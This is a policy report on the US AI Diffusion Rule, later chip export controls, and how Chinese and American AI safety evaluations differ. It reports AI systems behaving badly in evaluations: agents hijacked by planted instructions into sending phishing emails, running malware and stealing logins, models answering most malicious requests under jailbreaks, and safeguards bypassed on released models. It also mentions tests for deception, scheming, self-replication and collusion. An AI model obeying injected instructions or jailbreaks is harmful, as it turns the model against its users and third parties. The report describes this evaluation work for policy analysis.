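The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted every country into one of three groups for AI chip exports and set how much advanced computing power each group could buy. The FCC later took a similar approach to test laboratories, judging them largely by their country.

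BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. The rule is still relevant because it officially ranked countries by how much the United States trusted them with frontier AI, and because it let companies in less trusted countries get more chips if they accepted checks.

### The three groups

The United States already required licences to send advanced chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended that requirement to every country, with exceptions. The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training frontier models at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, and the chip counts below use that figure.

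| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | No licence for local companies that certify how they will use the chips | No licence if the facility meets security conditions |
| Middle | Every country not in the other two groups | Licences normally granted, up to about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 | Licences normally refused to local companies |
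| Bottom | China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

The limit for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for all licences from 2025 to the end of 2027. Once a country reached it, BIS would refuse further licences. A government could have its limit raised by up to 100 per cent by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips, but the rule set out no procedure for joining the 18. A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these purchases didn't count towards its country's limit.

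A company's home mattered as well as its location. BIS would treat the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, unless their developers had published the weights. BIS reasoned that a single theft would be extremely dangerous, since a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere. On paper, the control also applied to foreign developers who had trained their models on chips subject to US export law. A Shanghai developer with such a model could have needed an American licence to transfer its weights to another laboratory in the same city.

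The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. A Chinese company that published a strong enough model could therefore have freed some American models from US export controls. The rule also placed no new restrictions on people who used a model over the internet without holding its weights.

### Why those 18?

BIS gave two criteria for the top group. A country's government had to have measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted to forbidden users through resale or theft. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy goals it shared with the United States. These criteria covered export controls and strategic alignment, and neither required a country to have an AI safety regulator.

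Singapore and Kenya both belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, but BIS still put both in the middle group two months later. The rule did give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, a role in judging models' capability. Together with the Department of Energy, it would help determine which closed models were less capable than the best open-weight one.

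Safety was part of the rule's purpose. BIS wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights and largest chip clusters spread around the world. In the meantime, it used the ranking to decide where those weights and chips could go, rather than which countries' safety tests to trust.

The rule's top group only partly followed US alliances. It included Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, with which the United States has no mutual defence treaty, but left out 19 NATO members. It also split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and seventeen in the middle one.

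The FDA's judgments of medicine inspectors don't match the list either. Austria, Croatia and Malta were among the first countries whose inspectors the FDA accepted, but BIS put all three in the middle group. It put Germany, whose inspectors the FDA accepted later, in the top group. BIS published its two criteria and the names of the countries that met them, but no findings explaining why others, such as Portugal, fell short.

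### Accepting checks to get more chips

A company in the middle group could rely on a share of its country's allocation or apply to become a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS had approved in advance. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it into two forms.

The universal form was for companies based in the top group. One approval let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom group. However, they could keep no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

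The national form was the route for everyone else outside the bottom group. A company needed a separate approval for each country in which it wanted to build, and the process went roughly as follows:

1. The owner of the chips applied to BIS. It listed its current and potential customers and described any dealings with the governments or armed forces of countries in the bottom group.
2. BIS and other US agencies vetted the company. It had to be free of ties to military and intelligence users of concern, and to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from bottom-group companies.
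3. The two governments came to an arrangement. The guidelines made this a condition of approval, though another passage states only that Washington might seek assurances first.
4. The company secured the site. The server area could have no windows, guards had to patrol around the clock unless an alarm system brought a response within 15 minutes, and staff with unescorted access had to pass background checks. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the main security controls every year.
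5. The company reported twice a year on which chips it held, when they had arrived and who its customers were.
6. BIS could review the records on site. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status.

BIS also asked how an applicant would prove that the chips had stayed in the approved country. It suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby, since signals take longer to reach a chip that has been moved far away.

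Like New START, the national form relied on declarations backed by inspections. A company in Poland or India could use evidence to make up for some of the trust its country lacked.

Approval allowed a company to install up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in one country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. None of this counted against the country's own limit. Even a company that met every condition was still treated less favorably than the top group. BIS had set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need, and an approved company needed further permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a middle-group country.

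Data centres in China could not qualify, however closely they were inspected. China was one of two countries eligible for the programme's older, general form, which covered other goods, so BIS did not object to validating Chinese buyers in general. It objected to them as buyers of advanced chips because it had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services could put even small quantities to use. An inspector can confirm that chips are still where the owner promised to keep them, but this does not resolve an objection to the chips being there at all.

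### The same data centre in Japan, Poland and China

Suppose three companies each want to build a data centre at home with 20,000 H100s, which comes to about 316 million TPP.

The Japanese company needs no licence. It certifies that, unless BIS agrees, it will not pass the chips to anyone based outside the top group or rent them to such a customer for training a frontier model. Because the order exceeds 253 million TPP, BIS must receive the certificate before the first shipment. After that, the company can order as many more chips as it likes.

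The Polish company's order is far too large for the small-order exemption, so it applies for a licence and will probably get one. But its data centre would use 40 per cent of Poland's allocation through the end of 2027, leaving room for only one more of the same size. The company could instead become a validated end user. Its chips would then not count against Poland's allocation and it could expand further, but it would have to accept the vetting, security work, reports and on-site reviews.

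The Chinese company applies for a licence and should expect a refusal. It cannot become a validated end user, and moving the project to Osaka or Warsaw would not help, because its headquarters would still be in China.

None of the three has to show that it can test a model for dangerous abilities, or that its government can.

### Objections and withdrawal

Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, immediately objected to the division of Europe, arguing that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, because a German company that had bought chips under the exception for the top group would have needed American permission to transfer them to a Polish company.

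Nvidia, the leading seller of the chips, argued that the rule would weaken American companies and drive customers to foreign competitors. Countries that could not count on American supply would have a reason to seek chips from China.

Part of the rule's reasoning addresses these complaints. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions, so leaving most of the world uncontrolled carried a known risk. Small buyers were exempt, large ones could seek validation, and everyone could still use American models over the internet. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule. In April 2025 it asked for a lower limit on exempt small orders, because it thought smugglers could exploit the existing one, and for easier terms for middle-group countries with secure data centres.

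This is a reasonable defence of controls outside China, but a weaker defence of where BIS drew the line between countries. Without published findings, a Polish official could not tell whether Poland's export controls had lowered its ranking or how to improve them. It is unknown how many buyers would have turned to Chinese suppliers, because the limits never came into operation.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The announcement did not repeal the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed that the Commerce Department wrote in one version of its press release that it had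 "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. In a legal decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the rule was still in effect and that the department was acting as if it were not.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would have replaced the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026. It removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

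### What sorts countries now

The US government now sorts countries, companies and people by several measures that sometimes conflict, and no single list has replaced the Diffusion Rule.

The November 2026 rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also introduced new chip restrictions. It restored earlier licence requirements for countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted qualifying buyers with American parent companies.

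The rule also requires exporters to get a licence, wherever the data centre is, if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had dealt with rented computing mainly where customers might use it to train frontier models.

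US restrictions on chip sales to China had eased slightly by early 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued that January, officials would review applications to sell China chips of about the H200's class case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register include limiting shipments to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States and requiring the buyer to screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The United States would now accept conditions in place of trust for some Chinese buyers, which the Diffusion Rule had ruled out for data centres a year earlier.

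| | January 2025 rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Unlimited chips without a licence | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Poland | Limit of about 50,000 H100s, with validation for more | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Singapore | Same limit as Poland | Licence required from November, unless the buyer has a qualifying American parent |
| China | Licences normally refused | Case-by-case review for some chips from January, new limits on renting from November |

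The rule ranked Poland and Singapore equally, but the United States later treated them differently as it moved from limiting chip exports to most of the world to singling out countries where it suspected chips were being diverted to China.

Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI equipment. Members include Japan, South Korea and Britain. The United States therefore counts Singapore as a trusted partner in making and supplying technology, but requires licences for chips sent there. These policies can be consistent, because a reliable supplier can also be a busy port that smugglers use.

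In June 2026 the Commerce Department made a different distinction, between Americans and everyone else. Within days of Anthropic releasing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

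Of all these measures, the June order came closest to a judgment about a model's safety, and it did not rank countries. Japanese users lost access along with Chinese users. If the reports are right, the worry was what anyone could do with a model whose safeguards had failed, and a country's record on chip smuggling is irrelevant to that.

### From chip rankings to safety reports

CAISI could not have relied on a country's place in the top group to decide whether to accept its safety assessments. Norway qualified because BIS was satisfied with its technology controls and strategic outlook. If Norwegian testers reported that a model was safe, CAISI would still need to know whether they had tested for help with biological weapons and would have recognised it. BIS put China in the bottom group because it feared what Chinese institutions would do with advanced chips, but Chinese laboratories might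 still be able to measure a model's dangers accurately.

The checks on validated end users come closer to what a safety agreement would need. Annual certification, usage logs and dedicated machines for storing weights could help show that a model had stayed where its owner put it. With further checks on the files, they might also help show that the model in use was the one a laboratory had assessed. Even then, they would not show whether the assessment had covered the right dangers or whether the laboratory had reported them honestly.

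More practically, the ranking would have affected safety testing by deciding who could hold a model's weights. Testers with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and see what it can do without them. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Norwegian laboratory with adequate security could have received a closed American model without a licence. A Polish laboratory would probably have been refused, and so would one in Shanghai, however good its scientists were. The rule would not have stopped any of the three from questioning the model over the internet. Even that access is not guaranteed, since the June order, on its face, would have shut out British government testers as well as Chinese ones.

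## Do Chinese and American safety assessments test for the same dangers?

Chinese and American assessments cover some of the same dangers, but the two governments have different priorities. Chinese law requires public AI services to pass a test of what they tell people, which covers political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial harms. The US government's published tests of Chinese models focus on what a model can do, especially in hacking, and on how easily someone could misuse it. Researchers in both countries also test whether models can help with biological weapons, but a Chinese developer can register a public service without such a test.

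### What a Chinese chatbot must pass

CAC and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023. The measures are binding and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or promotes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. It also requires them to prevent discrimination and respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and their providers must file details of their algorithms.

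The measures contain no test questions or pass marks. Those are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is based on a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024, and it largely keeps that document's thresholds. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not automatically illegal. But officials use it to judge applications for registration, so developers offering a service to the public have a strong reason to follow it.

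The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. Each developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harm to the national image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health | 50 |
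| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers, for example about medicine | 20 |

The developer, or an outside firm it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and puts them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all from the first two categories. The testers draw at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

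The model has to discuss political subjects in a way the authorities accept, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse every political question. A third bank of at least 500 questions covers subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample.

The first category includes both content that the US government would also want a model to avoid, such as promotion of terrorism, and criticism that American law protects. An American consumer lawyer would recognize most of the other categories. None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. The 2024 technical document did include a request that developers watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it had no questions or pass marks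 for these abilities.

### Chinese tests for weapons and loss of control

These dangers are more prominent in a newer set of voluntary Chinese documents. In September 2025 TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* under CAC's guidance. It warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, that AI could make cyber attacks easier, and that systems might escape human control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* cites the framework's list of weapons risks as a sign that Beijing and Washington officially recognise the same danger. But the framework lists risks and countermeasures and does not set a test that developers can pass or fail.

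The nearest Chinese equivalent to Western frontier testing comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, sets two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. The red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment.

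The laboratory applied these thresholds to Chinese and Western models in a technical report that month. It tested seven areas:

- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biology and chemistry, and they wanted more detailed work on how an attacker might use the models.

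That finding is far more useful to Washington than a pass on the national standard, because the testers tested for the relevant danger and acknowledged their uncertainty. But the models they evaluated are now well behind the frontier, and no rule requires a company to hold back a model because of the laboratory's results.

Some Chinese developers have acted on such dangers anyway. In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards between 64 and 100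 per cent of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and repeat their tests.

### What American testers look for

CAISI tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its remit includes security flaws, "malign foreign influence", how widely people use foreign AI, and who is ahead in the international competition. The American tests therefore assess a rival's competitive position as well as the safety of its models.

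Its first large evaluation, published in September 2025, had both purposes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

Two of its tests concerned misuse. In the first, testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents built on frontier American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The second test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek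 model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI's later evaluations have varied in what they cover.

| Model | Published | Cyber ability | Safeguards against misuse | Chinese state narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Tested | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Tested | Not reported | Tested |
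| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Tested | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Tested | Hijacking, cyber and biology | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, with Britain | July 2026 | Tested | Cyber only | Not reported |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the model Z.ai released two months before GLM-5.3, is the most useful evaluation for comparing the two countries' aims. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of that software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent of the available points, compared with 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

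CAISI then tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to develop an attack step by step without a stated malicious aim. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

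The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the details were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, although it might not help anyone make a weapon. An earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 per cent, according to a translated American report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The two tests suggest that Chinese models have some relevant knowledge and that GLM-5.2 fairly readily answers requests for it. Neither test measured how much further an amateur would get with a model's help.

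American testers are still working out how to measure that help, which they call uplift. In November 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology opened the draft practices in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The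 network had no active defenders and included a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so success there does not mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

The US government's closer scrutiny of American models has a similar emphasis. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary, classified process for judging models' cyber abilities, with up to 30 days' access before release. The process largely leaves out misinformation, bias and social harms, which take up much of the Chinese standard.

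### Politics in both sets of tests

CAISI has also tested for the political content that Chinese rules encourage. It wrote politically sensitive questions and a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points, then measured how many of those points a model's answers agreed with. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent.

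CAISI used more questions to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking than DeepSeek V3.1, so the two models' scores are not comparable. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. This suggests that the developer or the training data had shaped the model mainly for a Chinese audience.

No single answer about what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 would do well on both countries' tests. CAISI's testers would not object to a model that described soldiers killing protesters, but the model's developer could expect trouble registering it in China. An answer that followed the official Chinese account would satisfy China's rules but raise the model's "CCP alignment score" in CAISI's evaluation.

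Washington also has political requirements, though they are much narrower. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The order covers government purchases, while the Chinese measures govern what the public can use. Beijing could still cite it as evidence that Americans also put politics into AI standards.

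Chinese officials have another reason to distrust CAISI's results. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Even if CAISI measures jailbreaks correctly, a Chinese regulator would have to explain why it relied on a tester whose minister uses the results to sell American products. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation on Huxiu described American claims of security threats as a way to lobby for suppressing China.

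### What a CAC registration tells Washington about viruses

Even if CAC has registered the Shanghai developer's chatbot, CAISI can learn almost nothing from the registration about whether the model would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

The developer may never have asked the model about viruses. Even if it did, the model could have given dangerous answers and still passed. Suppose the developer classed biological weapons under terrorism and used all 50 terrorism questions to ask about them. Those would make up 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank, or about 25 questions in a sample of 1,000. The model could give dangerous answers to all 25, answer everything else acceptably and score 97.5 per cent, well above the required 90.

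The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. The minimum for each risk is 20 questions in a bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 virus questions and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96 per cent, just above the required 95. The real process may be tougher, because officials also question services themselves before registering them, but they do not publish what they ask, and CAISI could not tell from the registration whether it was.

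The two countries also test different versions of the product. Chinese registration covers a service, including the filters that block forbidden words before they reach the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without those filters, and it warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. The downloaded version matters more to Washington, and even an accurate registration of the service might give no information about it.

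### What an American cyber test tells Beijing

Beijing would learn more from CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. People in Chinese hospitals and banks use Chrome too, so a model's ability to attack that browser matters in both countries. ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2's weights are available, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the test instead of taking CAISI's word. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but helps when the user doesn't state a purpose, which would be useful to any official trying to improve its safeguards.

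An American report on an American model would be harder for China to check. CAISI tests these models with the developer's cooperation and some safeguards switched off, which Chinese testers could not do. Beijing could see that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, but would have to trust that CAISI had reported the score honestly.

CAC also could not register a model based on an American cyber test. The test covers none of the 31 risks, and Chinese law requires CAC to consider political content regardless of how the model scores on hacking.

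Some American politicians doubt that even American tests are sufficient for Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that these models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, sharing a list of dangers with China would not be enough, because the models might also behave in ways that nobody has thought to test for.

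### Should different aims rule out recognition?

One view is that these differences make recognition impossible. A Chinese pass is a single decision covering subversion, privacy and false information, so an American agency that accepted it would endorse political censorship as a safety measure. China could not accept an American approval without waiving Article 4 of its own measures.

Aims also influence how testers spend their time. At the standard's minimum for each risk, 850 of 1,130 questions would be about core socialist values and discrimination, and the developer could choose the subjects of the 870 questions beyond those minimums. A company whose right to operate depends on those answers will probably hire more people who understand Party doctrine than people who understand viruses. The Chinese process could therefore produce testers who are skilled at assessing political content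 but not biological dangers.

This is a convincing case against recognising the whole assessment, but a much weaker one against recognising separate parts, because governments can accept a test result without accepting the other side's reasons for testing. Under the narrow form of mutual recognition, which covers only testing, a Shanghai laboratory could run an American biology test and report only that result, while CAC continued to assess the same model's political content.

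CAISI can evidently reach useful conclusions about hacking without scoring a model's politics. Its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not. The change may reflect limited time or a different interest in each model, so it does not prove that Washington has dropped the subject.

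| Part of an assessment | Where Chinese testing covers it | Where American testing covers it | Scope for accepting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Compulsory for public services | Some CAISI evaluations, with opposite aims | None |
| Discrimination and privacy | Compulsory for public services | Outside CAISI's published tests of Chinese models | Possible, but of little use against catastrophic risks |
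| Cyber attacks | Voluntary frontier testing | Central to CAISI's work | Good technically, difficult politically |
| Biological misuse | Voluntary frontier testing | Safeguards tested, methods for measuring uplift in draft | Strong shared interest, but no agreed test |
| Loss of control | Voluntary frontier testing | Absent from the five CAISI evaluations | Early exchange of methods |

Cyber testing offers the best evidence that different testers can reach the same result. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also shows the two models performing similarly on narrow cyber tasks.

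CAISI and the British institute are close partners that share methods, so the agreement does not show that an American and a Chinese laboratory would do as well. Those two laboratories could still run a public benchmark on the same downloaded model and compare every score.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment with Britain two weeks later. On mathematics benchmarks, CAISI found that leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai lowered the scores by 5 to 10 per cent. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need to specify the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and an acceptable margin of error, as well as the benchmark.

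The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which prevents a developer from training a model on the questions. It combined the scores with a statistical model used in school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

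p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 additional points means ten times the odds of completing a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek completed a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to complete it about 93 per cent of the time. Two laboratories using this formula could still rank models differently if they tested them on different tasks.

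A shared test would be most valuable in biology, but also hardest to write. Asia Society suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain abilities in these areas. It considers cyber more sensitive because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. Even in biology, though, CAISI keeps its questions private, and good questions about making a virus more dangerous could help an attacker. For a Shanghai laboratory to run the American test, Washington would have to hand over the questions. Otherwise, the two sides would have to write new ones together.

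Chinese scholars have proposed cooperating on parts of this work. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies cyber attacks, biological misuse and loss of control as shared risks and calls for joint discussion of safety testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods, but only reciprocally. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her as saying that China would not accept being drawn passively into review frameworks defined by the United States alone. Having a Shanghai laboratory run a test written entirely in Washington would come close to that, so jointly written tests are more promising.

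Because the assessments have different aims, the United States cannot treat a CAC registration as proof of safety, but the two countries could still accept each other's results on hacking or viruses. The larger obstacle is that the tests for these dangers are unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

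## Is there a regulator on each side whose word could be accepted?

Neither the United States nor China has a regulator that can both test a frontier model for catastrophic dangers and decide whether its developer may release it. Asia Society argued in July 2026 that in both governments, the people who know most about evaluating these models have little power, while the agencies with power lack the specialists. It accepts that mistrust remains a fundamental obstacle, but thinks this gap explains why cooperation can stall even when both leaders want it.

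Recognition usually requires a regulator with both expertise and authority. Before the FDA relied on a European medicines inspectorate, it checked that the inspectorate had legal powers as well as trained inspectors. An AI agency likewise needs legal powers to make a developer fix a danger its evaluators find, and without evaluators it may not know what to order.

### CAISI's weak position

CAISI is the US government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models, but it can test unreleased American models only if their developers agree. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as well as renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Developers can refuse even a friendly government; according to reports that September, OpenAI and Anthropic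 would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

Nobody has to act on CAISI's findings either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the agency's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But it reports that CAISI played only a minor part when its parent, the Commerce Department, cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days earlier. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

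CAISI also has little money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer, which counts part of a loan, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

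In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July. Some of CAISI's supporters value it for this work, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises its public comparisons of Chinese models with American ones. But Beijing has more reason to be interested in CAISI's findings on American models than in those on Chinese ones.

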